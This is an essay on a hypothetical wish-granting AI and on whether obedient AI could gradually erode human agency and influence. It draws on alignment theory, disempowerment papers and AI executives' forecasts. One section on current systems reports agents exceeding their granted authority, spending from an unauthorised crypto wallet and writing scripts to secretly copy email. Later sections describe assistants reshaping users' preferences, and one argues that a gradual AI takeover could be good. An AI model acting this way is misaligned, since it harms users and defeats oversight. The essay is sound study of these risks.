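# AI that grants every wish, and the gradual loss of human influence

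## What a wish-granting AI is and what people might lose

A wish-granting AI, loosely called a "lamp genie", is an imagined system that understands any request as the person meant it, fulfils it, and has no aims of its own. Nobody has built one. Imagining such a system helps separate one question from the rest of the debate about advanced AI: if machines did exactly what people asked, without rebelling or misunderstanding, could people still lose control of their own lives and their society over the years?

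Most genie stories are about a different problem, in which the genie grants the wish as worded and not as meant. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread, his wine and his daughter turn to gold. Tithonus gets immortality without youth and withers. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan see the same pattern in AI agents, programs that pursue a given goal over many steps with real accounts and credentials. They mention an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, and they propose measuring the problem with a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

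A wish-granting AI would have a genie coefficient of zero, meaning that it grants each wish exactly as the wisher meant it. A second worry is that the wisher ends up worse off anyway. Suppose a man asks his genie to answer his letters, later to manage his money, and later still to smooth over a quarrel with his brother. Each wish goes well, and he would make each of them again. After ten years, hardly anyone needs to speak to him, and he is out of practice at speaking to other people. Neither better wording nor progress on the Midas problem would have helped him, because no single wish went wrong. Such progress might even speed up this loss, since people will probably hand more of their affairs to a genie that makes no mistakes.

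### Genies in the theory of AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the genie a technical meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains how he distinguishes genies from oracles and sovereigns. An oracle only answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a narrow example. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be open-ended and long-term. Bostrom thought it would be good if a genie followed a person's intentions rather than their exact words, and such a genie would be close to a wish-granting AI.

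He also thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. The difference that matters here is how much say people keep. A genie waits for commands, so someone has to be there to give them. According to the summary, this is a disadvantage because human attention is slow, and AIs that need it may lose out to AIs that do not.

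Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the same type of machine, adds that a genie's tasks are limited in scope and that it can ask its user questions along the way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that is competent across most of what people can do.) In the discussion below the article, a defender of the genie design explains that the machine does not attempt very long-range forecasts: "that part is up to the humans". This matters for the second worry, because if the genie attends to the wish in hand, only the wishers are left to watch the combined effect of ten thousand wishes, and they may not be doing so.

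The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the same discussion that asking a person about every medium-term and long-term decision would soon become impractical. He described a variant of the genie that predicts what instruction its user would give, acts on the prediction, and consults the user only occasionally. According to Christiano, the predictions are the only new source of error. The user would have even less to do than the user of an ordinary genie, because the AI would act mostly on predicted instructions.

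### Safe wishes and intent alignment

Seven years before Bostrom's book, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided genies into three kinds in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). An owner can safely ask the first kind to do whatever he should be wishing for. Any wish made to the second kind is dangerous, and the third kind has little power or intelligence. His example involves no AI. A person in a wheelchair wants to get his aged mother out of a burning building and owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device can't take instructions in English, so he sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix leaves other harmful outcomes possible, because he cares about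 her life, health, state of mind and to some degree the family dog, and the distance measure includes none of these.

Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement, and that with such a genie nobody needs to make a wish. In a note of May 2024, he explained that his point was how much detail a superintelligent machine's motives would have to contain. He said he had never claimed that such a machine would fail to understand human values, although he is often misread that way.

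His safe genie closely resembles the wish-granting AI, but the two differ on requests that are bad for the person making them. The safe genie does what its owner should wish for, so it might leave some tasks to an owner who values doing things for himself. The wish-granting AI does what the person means by the request, so a student who asks for a finished essay gets one, even if writing it would have taught him something.

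The wish-granting AI has perfect intent alignment. Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers A's motives but not its knowledge or ability. If A goes to the shop for apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning that H prefers oranges would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

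A wish-granting AI is the limiting case of an AI that tries to do what H wants. It never mistakes what H wants and never lacks the ability to do it, so trying is the same as succeeding. Christiano found the phrase "what H wants" more problematic than the word "trying", and that difficulty remains even in this case. A person can want to get fit and also want to stay on the sofa, and the AI would still need some way of telling which want to serve.

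In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people imagine AI systems doing "all the things humans currently do for each other". He was describing helpfulness, but the phrase also describes a world in which people have stopped doing those things for each other.

### What the model assumes

One of the model's four assumptions is that the AI understands both a request and the unspoken conditions that a sensible person would take for granted. If Midas asked it for a golden touch, for example, his daughter would not turn to gold.

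It also obeys, meaning it does what the person asked and does not slip in anything else, whether for its maker's profit or for the person's own good.

The assumption that the AI can do anything possible is the most demanding one, and much of the argument depends on it. With such an AI, no one would need another person's help with any task. A servant that could only answer letters would still leave people plenty to do for one another. A real technology would probably reach this level in some kinds of work long before others.

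The assumption that the AI has no aims of its own needs more careful wording. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine built only to answer questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. The assumption therefore allows for goal-like processes inside the system, but the AI pursues only the steps that a request calls for. It does not seek money or its own survival, and it does not try to make its owner ask for more.

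The four assumptions leave a good deal unsettled, including how many people have such an AI. *From Superintelligence*, a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's book, lists the genie as a source of great power that might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, with limited protection against foolish use. That description applies if there is only one genie. If everyone has one, wishes conflict. Two bidders cannot both have the same house, and the four assumptions don't determine who gets it.

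It is also an open question who controls the AI. A person might own it or rent it from a company that could withdraw it at short notice. Bostrom gave dependence on a single human as one reason a genie might be less safe, compared with a sovereign, than it first appears.

The model also doesn't specify whether the AI may refuse a wish or offer unrequested advice. The notes on Bostrom include a genie that refuses when it predicts disastrous consequences, and another that previews the result before acting. According to the reading group's summary, the future is too large to describe in a short conversation, so the genie must choose which details to mention, and it can choose well only if it already knows which ones its owner would mind. Refusal and advice are design choices, so two AIs with the same understanding and skill could differ in whether they do either.

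### What people might lose

Discussions of this subject tend to run together agency, meaning and social role, although a person can lose one and keep the others.

Agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims and bring about outcomes by acting on them. Suppose a woman's AI has planned every holiday for ten years, and she has enjoyed them all. When a friend asks where she would like to go next, she has no idea. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A wish-granting AI achieves whatever goals people give it, so the danger is in how people set goals. The paper's list of goal-setting failures includes losing the ability to set goals in one domain, as the woman has with holidays, and replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. According to the paper, people can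 also lose control without any AI gaining it, as happens in the holiday example.

Meaning, in the everyday sense, is a person's feeling that what they do is worth doing. Suppose a man has grown vegetables for his family for thirty years, and an AI can now supply better ones almost immediately. He is still free to garden and still knows how, but he did it so that his family would eat better, and his work no longer helps them do that.

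A person has a social role when other people or institutions depend on what they do. A neighbour who mends everyone's bicycles has one until the AI mends them instead. She may still enjoy tinkering and have many projects of her own, but nobody comes to her for repairs. Gradual disempowerment is a theory about the same concern on a larger scale, that institutions become less responsive to people whose work they no longer need.

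Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over another. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players without dominating them. Incapacitation is the loss of a person's capacity to build a flourishing life, from food and shelter to friendships and meaningful pursuits. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

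The philosopher Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, and set aside slower routes and those led by people. His categories need some adjustment to fit an obedient AI. An AI without aims has no use for power over people, but its operator may, so the operator could still use it to dominate others. Incapacitation is harder to judge. Someone who can get food, shelter and company by asking has, in one sense, gained capacity. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that capacity is really theirs if it disappears when the service stops.

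People might be disenfranchised even if every command still comes from a human, though this seems impossible at first. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals might together cause this without aiming to, but he doesn't explore the possibility. A wish-granting AI is an especially clear example of a system with narrow goals.

Bales also distinguishes domination, which always has a victim, from the power to do things, which need not make anyone worse off. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while the patients grow healthy. This distinction favours the optimists, because a wish-granting AI in every house could in principle leave everybody more able and nobody less so. He also does not assume that all disempowerment is bad, since a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's.

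### How close current systems come

The AI systems of late 2026 outwardly resemble the model fairly closely. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle in Bostrom's sense, and the custom versions that OpenAI began linking to actions in November 2023 as genies; agents now send email, move money and write software on command. The clearest difference from the model is that they do not always obey. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of cases, according to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). In July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. An op-ed, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, rightly warns that this is not a failure rate for products on sale, because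 the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, including one in which an agent made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. On 18 November the company disclosed another case, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Schneier and Raghavan hold that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. That may explain the gym class, but the agent with the wallet had raised the question of permission in its written reasoning before it paid, which looks more like a failure to obey than a failure to understand. Agents in the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon tests stayed within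 their authority about four times in five, and people may well come to rely on agents with that record long before they resemble the genie of the model.

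## The view that people stay in charge and gain

Many people who expect AI to do almost everything do not expect it to leave anyone worse off. Some think a wish-granting AI would give people more control over their lives than they have ever had. Others accept that people might lose influence, but argue either that those who give it up by choice have not been wronged, or that a world where humans have little influence could still be very good. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

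### More options

A woman who wants to open a bakery today needs a loan, a lease, a licence, suppliers and somebody to do the accounts, and trouble with any of these can stop her. With a wish-granting AI, she only needs to want the bakery. She also seems to lose nothing, because she can still fill in the licence form herself. Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and gives money as an example. By that definition, a wish-granting AI gives its owner more power than money does, since it can also do things that nobody sells.

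The argument that people gain from AI that grants every wish has a gap. Once a baker's neighbours have such AIs too, no wish of hers will make them need her bread, so she has lost the option of a social role. An optimist can reply that every useful invention removes some roles, as when a bridge puts a ferryman out of work but leaves the town better off. That seems right about bridges, but the ferryman still had many other ways to be useful, and people might not have them once a machine can do anything.

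Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues for the optimistic view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026. He predicts that everybody will have a personal agent working around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances. With such tools, he writes, "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less". For example, his daughter loves to bake, so his agent plans a recipe for each weekend, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while the two of them bake. An AI that could do anything could also deliver a finished cake, but it would do so only if they asked, and an optimist would say that this is what being in charge means.

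### The comparison with staff

Rich and powerful people have had staff to carry out their wishes for centuries. A government minister has a driver, a diary secretary, a speechwriter and a team that drafts her letters. She may not have booked a train in fifteen years, and might do it badly now. Most people would still say that her staff give her more control over her life, because she can spend her time on what she took office to do. If able staff do not take away a person's control, it is hard to see why an abler and more obedient AI would.

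The comparison suggests that losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see their situation clearly or to act on their own values. The minister doesn't need to know how to book trains for either purpose. But if she can no longer follow a budget, she can't tell whether the policy she is signing does what she promised voters, and she has lost some control no matter how good her staff are.

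People who employ human staff also need such skills to catch a treasurer who steals or an adviser with an agenda. That reason doesn't apply to a wish-granting AI, which has no agenda. People would still need to be able to judge what is worth wanting and to notice when a wish was a mistake. Optimists have to believe that people would keep this ability while letting most others lapse. Researchers have begun to measure how AI assistants affect people's skills, which could provide evidence for or against this belief.

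Other people also need the minister in a way they don't need the owner of a genie, because her department cannot act without her signature. After retiring, she could keep all her staff and live very comfortably, but few people would still wait for her decisions. The comparison therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that people would keep control of their own lives than to the claim that they would keep a say in their society.

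Zuckerberg would protect people's say by giving everyone the same AI staff. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business, and calls the result a balance of power.

Giving both sides equally capable AI agents works well in court, because a case has merits that do not depend on the lawyers. It works less well when two bidders want the same house, because the richer one probably gets it. Equal agents cancel out differences in skill, but not differences in money, property or legal rights. They would help a poor person who negotiates badly, but could hurt one who negotiates well, because that skill was the person's only advantage.

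Zuckerberg's critics answered within days. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026) objected to the essay's focus on individuals but not to its promise that everyone should have access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, as calling Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development and to favour "controllable AI tools" instead. Zuckerberg would presumably call his agents controllable tools too, so the two men disagree mainly about whether very capable agents would remain tools.

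### What company heads predict about wealth and control

Heads of AI companies often talk about wealth and control together, but a person could have plenty of wealth and no control. Of the four whose statements follow, only Zuckerberg predicts that ordinary people will end up with more control.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short essay from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". By contrast, he wanted people to have greater agency as well as more goods.

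Zuckerberg's 2026 essay says people will stay in control only if they direct the great majority of machine intelligence towards their own goals. But he also thinks a laboratory must let its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself, or fall behind its rivals. He accepts that an AI doing this is directing its own goals, and finds it tolerable while the overall balance of power favours people. So not all the AIs in his future would be serving people's wishes, and the control he promises depends on how companies divide their computing power. Meta is one of those companies and would supply many of the agents. Zuckerberg says its board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models, in order to limit his own authority.

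In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become so plentiful in the 2030s that, given good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He recommends, but does not forecast, how control should be shared. He would like superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country holding too much of it, and would give users a lot of freedom within bounds that society sets.

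Altman says the first task is to make AI act on what people collectively want over the long term. He cites social media feeds as a failure, because they serve users' short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. A wish-granting AI would not exploit anyone in this way, but it would grant a short-sighted wish, so Altman's aligned AI is closer to Yudkowsky's safe genie.

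Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), expects AI to make people wealthy but thinks they probably won't stay in charge. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a July interview, he thinks the most likely outcome is an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". When asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he thought it unlikely and said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people.

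In The Economist's own article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk also suggests a "universal high income" for people whose work has become optional. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* compares this with Altman's "Universal Basic Compute", which would give people a share of computing power. That comes a little closer to control than a cheque does, because the share's owner could decide what the machines work on, though a large enough cheque could buy the same thing. Musk has had doubts about his own vision, and Fortune (2026) quoted him in January asking whether getting everything you want is "actually the future you want".

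Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has become more worried about control. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he argued that meaning comes mostly from relationships and would survive the end of paid work. He found the economic question harder. One arrangement he considered was an economy of AI systems that would give humans huge resources. The systems would decide who got what based on what they thought worth rewarding, a judgement derived in the end from human values. He offered this as one of several possibilities, each with many possible problems.

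By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was treating wealth and influence as separate problems. He proposes progressive taxation to deal with inequality, and thinks companies might keep paying employees long after their work has stopped having any value. He also describes another danger, in which a small group is so rich that it effectively controls government policy, while ordinary citizens have no influence because the economy does not need them. A generous payment would replace their wages without restoring their influence.

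All four men run companies that sell AI or plan to, and none offers much evidence about control beyond historical comparisons. Even so, their disagreement shows that people with similar knowledge of the technology, and a similar interest in selling it, can agree that it will bring abundance but disagree about whether humans will be in charge.

### Influence given away by choice

Suppose people do lose influence. A defender of the wish-granting AI can point out that nobody took it from them. The argument runs as follows:

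1. A competent adult may hand over a decision about their own affairs, provided they understand what they are doing and nobody deceives or forces them.
2. People hand decisions to a wish-granting AI in exactly this way, one wish at a time.
3. If no step in a series wrongs anyone, the outcome of the whole series wrongs no one.
4. Therefore people who end up with little influence after many wishes have suffered no wrong.

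The premise about a series of steps follows a well-known claim by the political philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". He was defending unequal property, but the same reasoning applies to unequal influence.

The conclusion leaves open whether people would be worse off. A man who gives his house away has not been robbed, but he still has nowhere to live. To show that people would be no worse off, the defender has to add that adults are usually the best judges of their own good, so what they keep choosing is probably good for them.

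Even then, people may never have chosen the overall result. If everyone in a village starts driving to a cheaper supermarket, the village shop may close even though every resident would have paid slightly more to keep it, because no one ever faced that choice. Thousands of sensible wishes might end in the same way. A defender of this view can answer that villages can make rules to save their shops, and that people could ask a wish-granting AI beforehand where their wishes were leading. They might also ask it to protect their influence, though whether that would work is a separate question.

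John Stuart Mill generally thought that society should leave people's choices about their own lives alone, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. His reasoning was that we leave a man's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, so the reason for respecting his choice no longer applies. The same reasoning would rule out the wish "run my life from now on, and ignore me if I object".

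The defender can say that ordinary wishes are very different from slavery, because a man who has his AI answer his letters can write them himself tomorrow, whereas a slave cannot quit. Mill himself accepted that people must continually agree to limits on their freedom, as long as they do not give it up altogether. This is a good answer for the first few years, but after twenty the man may have forgotten how to write a decent letter, and his correspondents may expect a reply within the minute. He still has the right to stop, which is what Mill's argument was about, but stopping is no longer easy. The defender can add that the AI would teach him to write again if he asked, much as Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor of unlimited patience, so the answer holds as long as the man might still want to ask.

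He may not want to, because people's preferences adjust to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If people say after twenty years that they don't miss having influence, they may have got used to not having it, and their contentment would prove little.

The defender has two replies. The first is that, unlike the fox who could not reach the grapes, people with a genie can get nearly everything they want, so they have little to talk themselves out of wanting. This is true of most goods, but a wish cannot make people needed again while everyone else has a genie too, and they might well come to say that being needed had never mattered to them. The second reply is that circumstances shaped our present preferences too. Amodei observes that hunter-gatherers might have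 imagined that life without hunting would be meaningless. Perhaps people today prize being useful because they have always had to be. If adaptation is a reason to doubt the contentment of people twenty years from now, it is also some reason to doubt our present alarm.

The consent argument is harder to apply to choices that cannot be reversed or that bind people not yet born. A child born forty years after the first genies might grow up in a world where AIs run the hospitals and the courts, and no living adult knows how to run either. The child would have agreed to none of this, and the earlier generation would have been deciding for others as well as for itself.

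The defender can reply that every generation makes choices for the next without asking. Nobody asked people alive today whether they wanted their country's borders, or whether they minded that their great-grandparents had stopped teaching their children to farm. The child would also inherit a wish-granting AI, which would obey her as readily as it obeyed her parents and would teach her to run a hospital if she wanted to learn. I find nothing wrong with this reply as far as knowledge is concerned.

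This view is less convincing about property and political power. If one generation let a few families acquire most of the land, or gave up elections as a nuisance, their children's wish to get the land or elections back would conflict with other people's wishes, and an AI could not settle that conflict just by obeying.

### Whether human influence is what matters most

A more radical defence accepts the loss of human influence but denies that it has to be bad. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced a paper on how people could lose influence in small steps as AI replaces them. In the comments, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss might be good from an impartial point of view.

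Barnett compared humanity with the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. In the same way, humans and AIs with different goals could both benefit from trade. The AIs might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. Parents think it is good that children grow up and pursue their own goals, and Barnett would extend this view to AIs as long as it happened "peacefully and lawfully".

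This position rests on preference utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies preferences, whoever has them. Barnett argued that the line between biological and silicon minds looks arbitrary on that view. The line between minds that can feel and minds that cannot is more plausible, and AIs might fall on either side of it.

A year earlier, Barnett had made a related point in the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He complained that the term "disempowerment" does not single out a future in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of world income but have a high standard of living. That would be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Barnett's case for calm applies only to this kind, not to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs.

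Another commenter, Ian Turner, doubted that things would stop there. He asked what humans would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own property and could live off it, as retirees live off savings and investments. Turner also asked what "lawfully" could mean once humans had lost influence over the law. Barnett replied that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, but that most people do not live in fear because the law protects them.

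Turner was not persuaded. He wrote that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. He added that if AIs earned better returns on capital than humans did, they would eventually own all the capital.

An invented example helps to separate Turner's claim about capital from Barnett's. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all capital and earn 5 per cent a year, while AIs own 10 per cent and earn 10 per cent, and both reinvest everything. After about 47 years the AIs own as much as humans do. After a century humans own only about 8 per cent, so Turner is right about shares, but their wealth has grown more than 130-fold, which is Barnett's point. Whether people could live well on it would depend on how much they had spent along the way, whether the AIs had bid up the price of land and energy, and whether the law still protected human property.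 On the law, Turner's argument is stronger, because the individual in Barnett's comparison lives under laws made by other humans, who need the same protection.

Much of this debate does not apply to a wish-granting AI, because Barnett's argument is about AIs with lives of their own. A wish-granting AI has no aims of its own, so it has no preferences for a preference utilitarian to count, and it owns nothing. When the aristocrats declined, millions of other people gained. If humans lost influence in a world of such AIs, that influence would pass to other humans or to nobody, and no new group of beings would flourish. Barnett also observes that a group can lose its share of power without its members becoming poor, and that point still applies.

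*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the paper, makes an argument that applies better to a wish-granting AI. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could handle many complex problems better than they do. Handing decisions to it could therefore increase people's "effective control of the situation", and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. An airline passenger has this kind of control, since she is much more likely to reach Lisbon if she leaves the flying to a pilot. But the comparison holds only if she chose to go to Lisbon. If an AI chose the destination too, it might choose well, but she would have no control over the outcome.

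Another commentary, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it a good one. But it calls this "super hard", with especially poor chances if people lose control unintentionally. People who make one wish at a time, each for a good reason, would probably lose control that way.

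## The view that constant help weakens the person helped

One worry about a wish-granting AI is that years of its help could change what a person asks for and what she can do without asking. The AI would then be partly granting wishes that its own help produced. Many arguments for optimism about such an AI take her wishes as given and address only whether granting them leaves her better off.

Something similar already happens with simpler tools. People who set reminders on their phones stop memorising their appointments, and drivers who follow a satnav may never learn the way. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Each use makes sense, because the tool saves effort and often does the job better. If an AI could do everything, people could offload every task to it. They might end up healthy, safe and comfortable but out of practice at nearly everything, including making up their minds.

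Stated this way, the worry leaves unclear which losses matter. Few people regret no longer knowing their friends' telephone numbers by heart. A convincing version would have to explain what agency is and how an obedient machine could reduce it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) tried to explain both in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*.

### How help changes what people want

Most definitions of alignment, including Christiano's, rest on what people intend or would judge acceptable. Mitelut and colleagues object that such definitions treat human judgement as if nothing influenced it. People's intentions come partly from biology and partly from their surroundings. An AI that someone consults all day is part of those surroundings, so it influences the intentions it acts on.

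Suppose a man asks his AI every evening what he might do. At first he also thinks of taking a walk, calling his sister or playing the piano. The AI suggests a film, he enjoys it, and after some months of this he no longer thinks of the piano. Mitelut and colleagues expect help with choosing to have this effect generally, with people considering fewer and fewer options until they nearly always make the same choice.

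They also think that, of a person's several objectives, the narrowing favors those that are easier to satisfy. A film is always available, while an evening with his sister depends on whether she is free. An AI that tries to keep him satisfied overall does best if he comes to care more about the easy objectives and less about the difficult ones. Over time, they argue, the easy objectives come to dominate and the range of options shrinks.

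Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out this step more rigorously in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat vegetables. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She then approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

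The standard mathematics of AI decisions represents what a person wants with a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, including through the AI's own actions. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. He rates the first one the AI shows him at −100. It converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI simply adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him gives the AI a positive total over any period longer than two steps.

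Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would remove this incentive, but it could trap someone whose original tastes were bad for him. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot built around the initial preferences of a patient called Charlie. The chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that he endorsed at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

A wish-granting AI would not set out to make Bob easier to please, because it isn't trained to maximise his satisfaction or clicks, unlike many of today's recommendation feeds. It could still do so as a side effect, since a man who watches a film every night may forget about his piano even if the AI gains nothing from films. But without the incentive, there is much less reason to think that help will always push people towards whatever is easy, and a man who gets good help with his piano practice may start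 to want harder pieces.

Alice's story also raises a problem that obedience does not solve. In another version, she tells her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food, and she means it both times. If the AI obeys the later instruction, she has no way to commit herself to anything, but if it obeys the earlier one, it overrules what she wants now.

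Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found faults in all of them. Some gave AI an incentive to influence people in ways they would not want, and others were so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having settled the theory.

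### Feeling in control

Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people would notice an AI taking over their decisions, because feeling in control of an outcome is different from causing it. They argue that the feeling evolved as a rough guide to real control, and that it was reliable enough for most of history. A very capable AI could reduce a person's influence over events while she felt as much in charge as ever.

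A small child turning a toy steering wheel in the back of a car feels in control when the car turns the same way, though he isn't steering it. A woman who always approves the plan her AI shows her each morning has more control than the child, because the AI would obey her if she said no. But if she can no longer think of another plan, she has nothing to compare this one with, and her approval may not add much. She could sincerely report feeling in control whether or not she could still think of an alternative. It therefore makes sense to examine how people use AI assistants, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does with real conversations, instead of relying on what they say about their own control.

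Mitelut and colleagues also claim that being predictable makes a person less powerful. They cite advances in recording brain activity, including an experiment that recorded a million neurons at once in mice, and some evidence that researchers could decode a person's choice before they are aware of making it. This part of the argument is less convincing. A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order takes no power from her. Prediction is dangerous when someone would use it against her, such as a seller who knows the highest price she would pay. An AI without aims would not do that, though the company running it might.

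### Scoring agency separately

An AI could satisfy people's intentions and feelings perfectly and still do harm if both are unreliable guides. Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose that the AI calculate how its actions affect human agency separately from how well it serves people's wishes. They define agency as a forward-looking ability to choose goals that serve one's well-being, which requires freedom from domination by others and the means to reach those goals.

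Their measure starts from a list of the goals open to a person, g₁ to gₖ. A function f gives each goal's contribution to her agency at time t, and her total agency F is the sum:

F(t) = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(gₖ, t)

After acting, the AI works out the new contributions and multiplies each by a weight. The weight is 1 if the contribution has stayed the same or grown, and ζ (zeta), a number the designer chooses, if it has fallen. A lower ζ makes losses count for more, and a ζ of minus infinity makes any loss unacceptable.

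As an illustration, suppose a woman has two goals open to her, writing her own letters and managing her own money, and each contributes 1. After the AI has written her letters for a year, she is out of practice, and the first goal contributes only 0.6. Her agency has fallen from 2 to 1.6. With ζ at 0.5, the penalised score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 = 1.3. If the AI had drafted the letters with her and kept her in practice, the score would have been 2. The AI would add this score to its estimate of how well each method serves her wishes, and choose the method with the best total. (The published formula asks for the lowest total, but the surrounding text describes maximising reward and penalising losses, so the highest must be the one intended.)

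The formula has a fault when ζ is negative. With ζ at −10, a fall to 0.6 gives −10 × 0.6 + 1 = −5. But if she forgets how to write letters altogether, the first goal contributes 0, so the penalty disappears and the score is 1. An AI using this formula would therefore rank forgetting completely above getting a little rusty. Penalising the size of each fall would correct this without abandoning the idea. A harder problem is that somebody has to list a person's goals and put a number on each, and the paper acknowledges that the calculation is challenging.

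They would add up these scores for everyone an action affects, which makes minus infinity much too strict. When two bidders want the same house, one of them must lose the goal of living there, so the AI could never help anyone buy a house. Carroll and colleagues found the same tendency towards inaction in their most cautious definitions. A finite penalty would allow the sale, but enough comfort could then outweigh any loss of agency. Mitelut and colleagues wanted a separate score to stop an AI from trading agency for comfort.

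They also conclude that AI systems rather than people should do the scoring. People's feedback comes from the same intentions that the AI may have changed, so they want to remove as much live human feedback as possible from judgements of safety. This is an odd way to protect human control. The woman who wants her letters written would have to accept a machine's verdict on how letter-writing affects her agency, and she might reasonably feel that having to accept it reduced her agency. Whether an AI should ever withhold help on such grounds is a separate question.

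The authors treat their proposal as a programme for research, and say that nobody has yet worked out even how to stop a benevolent, aligned AI from harming human agency. They suggest four lines of work:

- using game theory to study how a nearly all-powerful, truthful AI with no aims of its own could interact safely with people
- looking inside AI systems to find out how they represent the agency of others
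- turning established human rights, such as freedom from enslavement, into formal rules
- training models on biological data, including brain recordings, to learn how far a machine could predict behaviour

The last of these would also develop the predictive technology that they consider a threat, although their aim is to find its limits before somebody else does.

Their later claims are more modest and fit their evidence better. In 2023 they wrote that intent-aligned systems were guaranteed to reduce human agency, and that a safe AI must calculate agency separately. *Position* (2024), a later version for a machine-learning conference, argues that alignment to intent is insufficient and that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

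### From a small nudge to a single choice

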